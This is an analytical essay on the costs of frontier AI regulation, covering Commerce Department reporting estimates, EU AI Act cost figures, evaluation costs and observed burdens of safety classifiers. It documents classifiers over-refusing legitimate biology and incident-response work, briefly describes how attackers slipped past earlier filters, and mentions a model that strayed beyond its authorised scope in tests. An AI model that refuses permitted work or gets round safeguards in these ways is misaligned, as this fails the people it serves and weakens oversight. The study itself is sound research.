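In September 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed that companies report to it every quarter if they were training an AI model with more than 10²⁶ computational operations, or planned to within six months. Rules often use training compute, the number of calculations that go into making a model, as a rough stand-in for capability, because developers know it before they run any test. Owners of very large computing clusters would have to report too. Under the procedure in the department's Federal Register notice (2024), a company with something to report would receive questions about its security, the ownership of the model's parameters and its results on tests for dangerous skills, and would have 30 days to answer. The rule would not require it to run new tests.

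The department estimated the burden at 5,000 hours a year for all companies together, and thought that between zero and 15 companies were over the threshold. It gave no dollar figure and did not explain how it arrived at the 5,000 hours, although it had sent developers a mandatory survey on the same subjects that January and could have asked how long the answers took.

If 15 companies split the estimated 5,000 hours a year equally, each would spend about 333 hours, or two months of one person's time. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce read this figure as the department's maximum. But if the total is right and only five companies qualify, each would spend 1,000 hours. The department may instead have guessed the hours per company and multiplied by 15, in which case its estimate is 333 hours per company however many qualify.

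Industry groups thought the figure was too low. The Chamber surveyed its members and concluded that the quarterly reports would take the time of many technical experts. SIIA (2024), a trade association for software companies, objected to the quarterly schedule, which it said "poses significant operational burdens". Companies know their own staff better than a government department does, but they also benefit from giving a high estimate while a rule is open for comment.

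The best-known dollar figure comes from a trade press article, PYMNTS's *Proposed Commerce Dept AI Rule Could Hike Costs for Small Businesses*. Peko Wan, co-chief executive of Pundi X, told the outlet that companies might face staff costs of $570,000 to $815,500 a year. The article gives no method. Pundi X helps shops accept payment in cryptocurrency, so it is unlikely to train a model with 10²⁶ operations. At $100 an hour, Wan's range equals about 5,700 to 8,200 hours of work per company, or three to four full-time employees. That is more hours than the department expected the whole industry to spend.

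The department expected only "well-resourced technology companies" to qualify, so the concern for small businesses in the headline is also misplaced. Even if 15 companies each paid Wan's upper figure, the total would be about $12 million a year.

### Hours times wages

The usual way to estimate a rule's cost is to guess how many hours each company needs, then multiply by a wage and by the number of companies. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart 2025), an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, describes an example. California hired economists to estimate the cost of new privacy rules, one of which makes companies assess the risks of how they use personal data. After talking to people in the industry, the economists allowed 120 hours per company for the first year at a blended wage of $56.40 an hour, or $6,768 per company. The state's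 privacy law covers 52,326 companies, but the economists didn't know how many would have to do the assessments. They calculated the cost for a quarter, half and all of them, which came to $89 million, $177 million and $354 million, and took the average.

The number of companies therefore changed the total by a factor of four. The wage matters nearly as much. Rinehart points out that small firms would have to hire consultants at about $148 an hour, which raises the cost per company to $17,760.

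The hours are the hardest input to check. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 200 official paperwork estimates, the 50 largest at each of four agencies. Its *Paperwork Reduction Act* (2018) found that 76 of them did not convert hours into dollars. Agencies mostly worked from existing data and relied on professional judgment where they had none. One estimate was too low by as much as $270 million and another was too high by more than 12 million hours, and the reviewers responsible for checking the estimates missed both errors. Agencies had consulted the public beyond the required notice in 113 cases, but only six of those consultations concerned the hours.

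The review found errors in both directions, so it supports wide error bars rather than scaling every estimate up. Opponents of a rule still sometimes cite it as evidence that officials underestimate costs. Its sample leans towards forms with a long history, such as tax returns and truck drivers' logs. A first report on dangerous capabilities has no such history, and the Commerce Department wasn't among the four agencies reviewed.

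Rinehart also asked three chatbots to play a compliance officer at a company subject to each rule and estimate the hours needed. For the first year of the Commerce rule, the estimates were 280 hours from ChatGPT, 380 from Grok and 1,140 from Claude. He concludes that official estimates are probably all too low, but for this rule the ChatGPT and Grok estimates are within about a sixth of the 333 hours he started from. Claude's is more than three times as high.

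The exercise doesn't check the chatbots' answers against what companies actually spend. The chatbots may be repeating official estimates and industry complaints from their training data. Someone could test the method on a rule that has been in force for years by comparing the chatbots' estimates of hours with the hours companies logged. Until then, the exercise adds little. Rinehart calls all the estimates "heroic" and offers the chatbots as a "gut check".

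His long-run totals for California also appear to be ten times too high. He values the risk assessments at $4 billion to $7 billion over ten years, but the official figures he uses, $207 million in the first year and $31 million to $62 million in each later year, add up to between $450 million and $700 million when discounted at his rate of 2%. His totals for California's rule on automated decisions are too high by the same factor. The government's auditors found this sort of arithmetic error too, and it matters more than any of the disagreements about wages.

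### Where €400,000 and 17% come from

People discussing the EU's AI Act often say that compliance costs up to €400,000 per system, or that it adds 17% to the cost of development. Both figures come from one study, which the Brussels think tank CEPS wrote with the consultancies ICF and Wavestone to support the European Commission's assessment of its own proposal. The Commission published the study on 21 April 2021, according to DataGuidance's *Study for European Commission estimates AI regulation compliance to cost 17%*. That was more than a year before ChatGPT was released. The figures are for "high-risk" AI systems, meaning systems for particular sensitive uses, such as grading students or deciding who gets into a school. The Act as adopted has different rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk.

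The figures became widely known through the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act. In its press release, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, Mueller added that a small or mid-sized firm with a high-risk system would pay up to €400,000. The researchers whose numbers he had used objected. According to CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), the €31 billion probably came from applying the 17% to all investment in AI, although their study assumed that only 10% of systems would be high-risk. The 17% also applies in full only to companies that meet none of the requirements already, and most companies do some of the work, such as checking that their systems are accurate.

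Correcting only for the 10% share reduces the €31 billion estimate to about €3.1 billion over five years. The Commission expected the share to be between 5% and 15%, which gives €1.6 billion to €4.7 billion. Allowing for what companies already do would reduce the estimate further.

CEPS traces the €400,000 to two numbers that Mueller probably added together. Setting up a quality management system (documented procedures for designing, testing and correcting a product) costs €193,000 to €330,000, and maintaining it costs another €71,400 a year. The €400,000 is therefore about the highest setup cost plus one year's maintenance, for a firm with no existing system. The firm can use the same system for its next product, which then costs less to bring into compliance.

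Mueller defended including the cost of quality management. In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff reply that most companies making AI systems already have quality management and that counting it would be "misleading". Each position fits some companies. A manufacturer of medical devices has had such procedures for decades, while a start-up selling its first hiring tool probably has none. The right average depends on how many firms of each kind there are.

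CEPS was defending its own work, and concedes that researchers could reasonably challenge both the 10% share and the cost estimates. Haataja and Bryson, in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, criticise both the Commission's and the Center's analyses, and call the Center a "high-profile US lobbyist".

Later papers repeated these figures without some of their qualifications. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, apply the €400,000 to "some AI systems and models" and expect an overhead of up to 17% on "affected AI efforts". Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, write that compliance could account for up to 17% of the total expense of an AI system, without limiting this to high-risk systems. Neither paper depends on the exact number, but a reader could easily conclude that 17% applies to a frontier model, which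 would mean €170 million in compliance costs for a model that cost a billion euros.

Newer industry estimates, even if accurate, also can't be converted into a cost per frontier model. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* puts the initial cost at €320,000 to €600,000 for a 50-person company with a high-risk product, and up to €150,000 a year after that. Digital Watch's *DIGITALEUROPE urges changes to EU AI Act rules for industry* reports a trade association's estimate of about €3.3 billion a year for the whole Act.

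### What a frontier model might cost to assess

One estimate does cover general-purpose models. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of complying with Article 28b, the European Parliament's proposed rules for such models. The Future Society considered this draft the strictest version then under negotiation. The non-profit, which wanted binding rules, used the result to argue for stricter ones. It counted only the work the draft would add to what developers already did. The table gives its estimates per model, with totals added.

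| Training compute | Internal evaluation | External evaluation | Documents and quality management | Total | Share of investment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10²⁴ operations | €363,000 | €101,000 | €360,000 | €0.82 million | 1.34% |
| 10²⁵ operations | €483,000 | €138,000 | €360,000 | €0.98 million | 0.42% |
| GPT-4 (about 2 × 10²⁵) | €508,000 | €161,000 | €360,000 | €1.03 million | 0.22% |
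| 10²⁶ operations | €644,000 | €410,000 | €360,000 | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

The estimate for internal evaluation assumes that five people, two of them specialists in attacking models, work for three months at San Francisco salaries, and that the work takes a third longer for each tenfold increase in compute. For external evaluation, The Future Society consulted experts and looked at comparable industries, such as medical devices and the approval of new cars. It also assumes that the model fails its first external evaluation and needs a second.

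The last component is almost the same as Mueller's figure. It includes about €330,000 for a quality management system and up to €30,000 for documentation, both from the Commission's 2021 assessment. One side cites the €330,000 as a threat to small firms and the other calls it negligible only because they compare it with different amounts. It is a large sum for a company with 50 employees but about 0.02% of a €2 billion investment.

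Dividing compliance costs by total investment understates the burden. The Future Society counts the full price of the training chips toward each model, although developers reuse those chips for later models. If only a quarter of the hardware cost were counted, the share would rise from 0.07% to about 0.26% for the largest models, and from 1.34% to about 1.8% for the smallest. The conclusion would still hold, but it is less secure if the compliance cost estimates are far too low. At ten times the estimate, compliance would still take under 1% of the investment for the largest models, but more than 13% for those at 10²⁴.

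The real cost is probably higher. The estimate is based on a draft of the law, not the version the EU adopted, and it leaves out the computation used in thorough testing. It also omits the protection against theft that the Code of Practice now requires, which could easily cost more than everything in the table.

Nobody seems to have published a market price for a full dangerous-capability evaluation. The Future Society warns that academics and non-profits do most external evaluations, so their fees are a poor guide to a commercial auditor's. But the parts of an evaluation can be priced separately. The Code's 20 business days would cost about €120,000 for The Future Society's five-person team. Computation for hacking tests costs much less. At AISI's average of about $10 per attempt, ten attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost about $10,000.

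Fine-tuning a model to bring out its worst abilities can cost far more. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with a seven-figure computing budget, and a developer has to spend on the same scale to match one. Trials that measure how much a model helps people with laboratory work also need participants, supervision and weeks of work. A reasonable range is therefore from about a hundred thousand dollars for a limited outside review to several million for a serious attempt at worst-case elicitation. This range combines separate figures, and no one has checked it against actual spending.

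Credible estimates are hard to find for the frontier rules now in force or on the way, including the EU's safety chapter, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the audits that Illinois will require from 2028. The Commerce figure could serve as a rough guide to the cost of their reporting duties, since the information involved is similar. The Future Society's external evaluation is the nearest comparison for an Illinois audit, but checking whether a company follows its own safety policy is different work from testing a model, and an audit could cost more or less. The estimates also don't show how costs vary with company size, though some of these laws exempt smaller firms.

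### The margin's own share

None of the figures so far isolates the cost of a safety margin. CEPS and The Future Society both subtract the cost of what a company would have done without the rule. Estimating the margin's cost also requires subtracting what the same rule would have cost with a narrower margin.

Very little of the cost of evaluation is due to a wide margin, because whatever the margin's width, a developer has to test a model to learn whether its score falls inside it. The requirement to test usually comes from a compute threshold. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶. The developer of a model above the relevant threshold already has to produce documentation and reports, and narrowing the capability margin by 10 points wouldn't remove any of that work.

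Suppose that the ten models from the earlier example were all trained with 10²⁶ operations, so that each incurs The Future Society's estimated €1.41 million regardless of its score, or €14.1 million in total. Suppose also that a developer must repeat both evaluations, for another €1.05 million, when a model scores inside the margin. The 9.2-point margin includes four models, so the repeat evaluations cost €4.2 million. The 16.7-point margin includes eight, which raises that cost to €8.4 million. The wider margin therefore adds €4.2 million, of which €3.9 million is for harmless models. Attributing all compliance costs to the wider margin would give about €22.6 million, more than five times what it adds.

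The Code's lighter duties for a "similarly safe or safer" model make it possible to price a margin directly. In the earlier example, a 5-point margin disqualified a model that scored 79 against a reference of 80. With a 1-point margin, the model would have qualified and its developer would have saved between €138,000 and €410,000 on outside evaluation at The Future Society's prices. This cost is small, and it comes from the margin's width.

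A wide margin can reduce the cost of testing. A company that can't tell whether its model exceeds the threshold can spend months trying to find out, or it can classify the model as over the threshold as a precaution and stop testing. Stopping saves perhaps a million dollars in evaluation, but the company must then pay for the filters and restrictions that follow.

The total compliance cost depends mostly on how many models the margin brings in. In December 2023 The Future Society counted ten models above 10²⁴ operations from six private companies. Two of the ten were above 10²⁵, and none was above 10²⁶. In September 2024 the Commerce Department wrote that its 10²⁶ threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". Both assessments are now old, and the number of models trained past a fixed threshold can only grow.

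Even in the 2023 count, the cost of a wide margin depends heavily on whether the rule has a compute floor. With a floor at 10²⁵, compliance would have cost about €2 million in total for two models, and the other eight would have been exempt however wide the capability margin. Without the floor, a margin wide enough to catch all eight would have added €6.6 million, more than quadrupling the total. Compliance also takes a larger share of investment for these smaller models, at 1.34% against 0.42% at 10²⁵ and less above it. If capability tracks compute at all, they are the models most likely to be harmless.

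The cost per model varies little, so the total is roughly that cost times the number of models. If a wider margin catches 20 more models a year and each has to repeat its evaluations, the extra cost is about €21 million. For 100 models, it is about €105 million. An error in the number of models changes the total as much as an error of the same percentage in the cost per model, but the number of models is harder to forecast because it depends on how many developers reach a given capability and how fast test scores rise.

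In the decision model, an obligation that cost $1 million per model and prevented only 1% of a $2 billion loss still justified a margin of about 13 points. Repeating the evaluations also costs about $1 million, so these estimates give little reason to narrow the margins for testing and reporting unless they prevent almost nothing. The argument changes if a score inside the margin triggers strict filters, limits on who may use the model or a ban on releasing its parameters. None of the advance estimates includes the revenue lost to such safeguards or the computing power they use, which can be worth far more than five people's salaries for a few months.

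## Observed costs of precautionary safeguards on closed models

Some closed models have had strict filters since 2025, so some of the costs that advance estimates leave out are now on record. The most useful cases are precautionary classifications, in which a developer was unsure whether a model had reached a capability threshold. These cases are an imperfect natural experiment because developers introduced new models and new filters together and have published error rates for only some of the filters.

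### Three precautionary classifications

Anthropic's safety policy ties sets of precautions, called AI Safety Levels, to a model's capabilities. According to Anthropic, a model needs the higher level when it reaches a threshold or when the company has not yet determined that the model is "sufficiently far below" one, a capability margin with no number attached.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections before it had determined whether the model needed them. Its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had not needed them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the step as preparation for models that were increasingly likely to meet the ASL-3 threshold. The company said it might remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

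Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards have two parts. The first, which users would hardly notice, protects the model's parameters from theft. It includes more than 100 security controls, such as a rule that two people must approve access to the parameters. The second uses smaller AI systems called classifiers to read requests and answers and block those that would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic aimed the classifiers at long chains of instructions, not at single facts like the formula for sarin. It conceded that they would sometimes block legitimate requests, and it exempts some users from them.

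OpenAI's safety policy has a "High" and a "Critical" level for each dangerous skill. In July 2025 the company rated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and operate a computer, as High in biology. It had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm, and called the rating a precaution. By February 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) described High as the usual treatment for the company's recent models in biology.

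The same document rates GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High in cybersecurity, the first time OpenAI had given a model that rating in this category. The stated reason was that the company could not rule out that the model was capable enough to warrant the rating. Shortly before, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* had judged the preceding model, GPT-5.2-Codex, to be very capable in cybersecurity but below High.

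After the High rating, OpenAI used classifiers to detect suspicious activity. Its *Cyber Safety* warned developers and security professionals that the system might send their requests to the older GPT-5.2. OpenAI expected this to affect "a very small portion of traffic" but gave no rate. It offered verified users a way around the restrictions, and security teams could apply to an invitation-only programme for more permissive models. OpenAI also set aside $10 million in credits for building defensive tools, according to Fortune (2026).

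Sending a request to an older model harms the user less than refusing it, because the user still gets an answer. For an ordinary programming question, that answer may be almost as good as the newer model's. For hard security work, the difference in quality may be the reason the user paid for the newer model.

### What the filters cost on ordinary traffic

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's research behind the Opus 4 classifiers, gives the best figures on how such a filter affects refusals and computation. Anthropic measured refusals on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations from the Claude website. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which Anthropic notes was not statistically significant. The classifiers added 23.7% to the computation needed to answer a request.

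*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic then made the filter stronger and cheaper to run. The old system judged requests and answers separately, so attackers could get around it by scattering a harmful question through a computer program or by having the model call chemicals "food flavorings" in its answer. A new classifier that read each answer alongside its request caught more of these attacks but cost about 50% more to run.

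The researchers reduced the computation in two steps. They put a small classifier in front of the large one, so the large one examined only about a tenth of the traffic. Then they replaced the small classifier with a probe, a simple formula that looks for signs of harmful content in calculations the main model has already done. The final system needed less than a fortieth of the computation of the original classifier.

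| Safeguard | When | Conversations affected | Extra computation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First classifiers | January 2025 | 0.38 points more refusals | 23.7% |
| Redesigned classifiers | January 2026 | 0.05% flagged | about 1% |
| Fable 5 at launch | June 2026 | under 5% of sessions | not published |

The computation figures are consistent. Increasing 23.7% by half gives about 36%, and a fortieth of that is 0.9%, close to the 1% reported in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. The new system used less computation without weakening protection. Testers found one serious weakness in it in 198,000 attempts (0.005 per thousand), compared with 13 in 695,000 (0.019 per thousand) for the first system.

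Cheaper classifiers justify a wider margin. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion a year on computation for a model. If the classifiers add 23.7% to that, they cost $237 million, and the cutoff formula with the earlier inputs (a $2 billion loss from a missed model and a bell curve for the elicitation gap) gives a margin of 11.2 points. If they add 1%, they cost $10 million, and the margin widens to 17.9 points. Both margins are upper limits because the calculation omits the harm from refusals.

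Anthropic describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate on harmless queries, while Cunningham and colleagues describe it as the share of all traffic that the system flagged while running silently in the background. Some of the flagged traffic may have been real misuse. Under either definition, the classifiers wrongly block at most about one exchange in 2,000. The rate doesn't include refusals by the main model.

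An average over all users also doesn't show which users are refused most. If one conversation in 200 involved professional biology, and every flag fell on one of those, biologists would lose 10% of their conversations and other users would lose none. The one-in-200 figure is hypothetical, but only data on specialists can rule out a similar concentration of refusals.

### A wider filter in 2026

The downward trend in wrongly blocked requests ended in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5. Anthropic built Fable 5 for general use on the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which it offers to a small group of cyber defenders with some of the safeguards lifted. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities by training on its answers, an older model answers instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on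 average, that it had tuned the classifiers to be cautious, and that most biology and chemistry requests would go to the older model.

The 5% figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 0.05%. The first is a share of sessions and the second a share of exchanges. Fable's filter also covers more subjects, and when it triggers, users get a weaker answer, whereas earlier users got none. Even so, a ceiling a hundred times higher allows a far greater burden.

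Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a change in August cut these biology handovers by about 85% in testing. Questions about lab results, symptoms and schoolwork now mostly reach Fable 5, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design don't, so Anthropic says the model still isn't usable for professional biology research or drug development.

The same announcement describes a "safety margin" inside the classifier, made up of very likely harmless requests that the filter blocks anyway. This margin applies to requests rather than to the model's capabilities. Fable 5 doesn't appear to be over-included, because Anthropic's tests indicate that it could help a malicious user considerably. The burden on its biology users came from the breadth of the filter, so a narrower capability margin would not have reduced it.

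Some safeguards burden users without refusing their requests. Anthropic now keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers, to look for attacks that spread over many requests. Its classifiers on newer models also check files, search results and stored memory, and Anthropic says text the user never typed can therefore trigger a handover.

### What biologists and their software meet

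No survey seems to have counted how often closed models refuse to help biologists with legitimate work. The independent evidence consists of individual complaints and tests that use realistic requests.

For *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin et al., 2026), 14 experts wrote 61 routine tasks based on published studies and 46 dangerous ones whose hazard was hidden in an attached file. One routine task was to design small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, the first step in some antivenom research. One dangerous task was to find a way to produce an unnamed protein that could be recognized as toxic only from its sequence.

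The researchers ran each task three times on 16 combinations of model and supporting software. These systems refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the dangerous ones. Most refused the harmless routine tasks more often. Systems that refused more of one kind also refused more of the other (a correlation of 0.91), which suggests that the filters were reacting to words like "pathogen" rather than to the biology.

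Wintermute and colleagues also separated refusals by the provider's filter from refusals by the model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refused 4% of the routine tasks itself, and the filter stopped another 40% before the model saw them. If the model had refused those at the same rate as the tasks it did see, then without the filter it would have refused about 7% of all tasks, and the filter would account for roughly 37 of the 44 percentage points of refusals. The stopped tasks probably sounded more alarming, so the filter's true share is likely somewhat smaller.

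The authors work at biotechnology companies with an interest in permissive models. They argue that a developer who refuses the 61 routine tasks applies a stricter standard than scientific journals do, but they don't claim that an ideal system would accept all of them.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 protein-design tasks, each written for three targets: an ordinary human protein, a protein from a more dangerous organism, and one from a toxin or an organism under strict legal control. For example, one task is to design a molecule that binds to a human growth-factor receptor, a tuberculosis protein or a staphylococcal toxin. Refusal rates on identical prompts ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% across 19 models.

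The provider was the strongest predictor of refusal. Going through Anthropic's service multiplied the odds of refusal by 21, with a plausible range of about 6 to 78 after accounting for the small number of models. Nearly all of Anthropic's refusals carried the same reason code, so a central filter probably produced them. Rewording the general instructions to the model changed refusal rates by at most 6.7 percentage points for Anthropic's models and by 27 to 87 points for the others in that test.

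Weidener and colleagues scored how well each model separated dangerous prompts from harmless ones, essentially by subtracting the share of harmless prompts it refused from the share of dangerous prompts it refused. Refusing more prompts did not mean a higher score. Grok 4.20 scored highest, at 0.787 out of a possible 1, but ranked seventh in total refusals. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and refused no more of the dangerous prompts.

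However, the benchmark labels a prompt dangerous based on its target, and designing something that binds to a toxin is often a way to neutralise it, so some of the refusals that improve a model's score would have blocked useful work.

Neither test can show how much of this burden comes from a capability margin, since neither compared the same model with and without its classification. Models were also refusing specialists before any of these classifications. An earlier test that Weidener and colleagues cite found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 73% of questions about controlled substances, while a model from Mistral tried to answer all of them.

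A model can refuse dangerous requests at a high rate without often refusing harmless ones. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* introduced a test that scores both. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the developer's own results for its model, Beam. Beam refused 64.6% of 398 high-risk requests, the second-highest rate among 13 models, and was only slightly worse than the others at allowing 144 harmless ones. If that holds up outside the developer's tests, much of the current burden on biologists comes from crude filters, which developers can improve without accepting more risk.

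Individual complaints add detail but don't show how common wrong refusals are. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, an academic objects to blanket refusals of ordinary biomedical work, and to special access that favours selected institutions over universities in Brazil and other countries outside the main research centres. Verification programmes reduce wrong refusals for people who are admitted, but they don't help qualified scientists who lack the right affiliation, and everyone else has to spend time on verification.

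Some refusals are hard to evaluate. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reports that the company stopped a request for help with a grant proposal to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible. Such research can lead to vaccines but can also produce a more dangerous virus. The researchers used Claude through a third-party platform that automatically passed rejected prompts to another AI model, so one company's refusal may have barely hindered them and protected nobody.

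### Security work and the Hugging Face break-in

The best-documented case of a safeguard obstructing legitimate security work comes from July 2026. Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models and datasets, found that an intruder had used a malicious dataset to run code on one of its servers, then stolen credentials and moved through its internal systems over a weekend. AI agents carried out the attack. Fortune (2026) later reported, citing OpenAI's account, that the agents ran on a combination of OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model.

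After a security incident, Hugging Face investigators had to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that they first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the work because it involved submitting large amounts of real attack code. Fortune identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused "a large part of that work". The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. The analysis then took hours instead of the usual days.

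The Hugging Face case shows that a filter can block urgent defensive work by people plainly entitled to do it, but one case can't show how often this happens. Hugging Face has not said how much time it lost to the blocked attempts. Using AI cut the analysis from days to hours, and that saving is a rough upper limit on the loss, since at worst the analysis would have been done without AI. The actual loss was smaller because a substitute was available.

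Hugging Face had the staff and computers to run a large model itself, but few victims of an attack would have such a model readily available. A hospital or small manufacturer usually lacks those resources. Special access for verified defenders is of little use to a company that hasn't enrolled before the break-in. Hugging Face advises others to set up a capable model of their own in advance, partly to keep stolen credentials from leaving their systems.

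Hugging Face wrote that its account was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, went further and told Fortune that closed models are dangerous to rely on during an attack. He has a commercial interest in that view because Hugging Face's business depends on open-weight models, but the company would have had little reason to invent a refusal that the provider could check in its own logs.

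Other reports from that month offer less evidence. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the Chinese model Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to work on, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). He was arguing against limits on American models, and nobody seems to have independently repeated the exercise. *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack*, an issue of the newsletter The Batch, mentions that the writer's own team had a similar experience. Cybersecurity has no equivalent of the biology benchmarks, so the share of defensive work that filters stop is unknown.

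The break-in is also weak evidence about over-inclusion. Anthropic put strict filters on Fable 5 because it believed the model could make cyberattacks substantially easier and cheaper. If Anthropic was right, the model belonged under the rule, and a narrower capability margin would not have stopped the filters from wrongly blocking Hugging Face's requests. A filter that could distinguish an investigator from an attacker would have helped, as would a quick way for a known company to prove its identity.

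### Were the classified models over-included?

One experiment bears directly on Claude Opus 4. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to work for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one used in gene therapy. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone.

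The researchers counted how many people completed the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%), so at face value AI did not help.

The trial was suited to judging Opus 4 because participants had the model from the first day, along with Anthropic's Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 models and several OpenAI models, including o3. The safety classifiers were off, so the trial measured what the models could do without the ASL-3 filter. Participants could switch between models freely, so the result reflects the whole group of models, not Opus 4 alone.

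The trial provides much less evidence about OpenAI's classifications. It did not include ChatGPT agent, and GPT-5 came out on 7 August, about two weeks before the trial ended. GPT-5.3-Codex did not exist yet, and its rating concerned hacking anyway. OpenAI seems never to have published a later test showing whether that model was above or below the High level.

With only nine successes in total, the trial's null result rules out very little. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. Because so few did, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI access could have cut the success rate by about three quarters or raised it from 6.6% to about 17%.

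Finer measures suggest that AI gives a modest benefit. Of the people with AI, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without it, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In a statistical model that pools all the tasks, AI makes success at a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the test they registered in advance.

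There is no agreed number for how much help is too much, so it is unclear whether a 1.4-fold improvement puts Opus 4 below the red line. Suppose the line were a doubling of a novice's chance of success. Fitting a bell curve to the logarithm of the pooled estimate gives about a 13% chance that the true effect was at least that large, so there would be about an 87% chance that Opus 4 was over-included.

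The classification would still be justified. At a 13% chance of danger, and if missing a dangerous model still costs $2 billion, a safeguard is worth using under the cutoff formula if it costs less than about $300 million per model. The limit is 13/87 of $2 billion because the safeguard's cost is wasted only in the 87% of cases where the model is harmless. The 2025 classifiers would have cost $237 million for a developer spending $1 billion on computation, or about four fifths of the limit. At the 2026 overhead, the filter is easily justified.

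There are reasons to put the chance of danger above 13%. The participants were novices with four hours of training in how to use AI, and 40% of those with access never uploaded a picture to the model. A determined group with better tools would get more out of the same models. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate and point to newer systems with specialised biology tools. One reason to put the chance lower is that the laboratory was already equipped and the materials were in stock, which is much easier than starting from nothing.

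The trial also illustrates the gap between written tests and laboratory work. Weidener and colleagues note that o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on a test of practical virology questions, but participants who could use o3 rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A safety margin based on written tests may therefore include many models that would give a novice little help in the laboratory. Written tests may be a better guide than the trial to how much a model would help an expert who can recognise a wrong answer.

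These results took more than 22,000 hours of participants' time and appeared nine months after Anthropic had to decide about Opus 4. By then newer models had replaced it.

If Anthropic over-included Opus 4, doing so may also have had a benefit. Anthropic said that adopting ASL-3 early let it develop, test and refine the protections before it needed them. Within about eight months, it had a filter that cost a small fraction as much to run. Some of that progress would have come anyway, because the company had been working on classifiers before it classified Opus 4.

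### Restrictions that had other causes

Several of the most visible restrictions of 2026 are not evidence of over-inclusion. In September OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as having reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, not just as being close to it, and limited access to its full hacking skills. Later that month, according to Reuters, the company shelved the planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. That was a problem with the model's behaviour, which changing the width of a capability margin would not have fixed.

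Anthropic kept its first Mythos-class model from the general public in April 2026 because it judged the model's skills posed significant risks. It released Fable 5 in June, once it considered its filters strong enough.

Soon afterwards, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 became temporarily unavailable. PBS reported that Amazon's chief executive had told White House officials that researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The government responded with export restrictions, and Anthropic said it could comply only by cutting off all its users. The episode gives some idea of what customers lose when a model is withdrawn without notice. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, one customer warns that a blunt restriction can slow the repair of security flaws and push people towards less transparent workarounds.

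### What holding back a model costs its developer

Nobody seems to have published a monetary estimate of what a developer loses by holding back a closed model. The $10 million in credits that accompanied GPT-5.3-Codex is a subsidy for defenders, not a measure of lost sales. Anthropic said that waiting for a more precise biology filter would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months, and chose to release it with almost all biology blocked. It evidently expected to lose less by temporarily restricting biologists than by making all its other customers wait.

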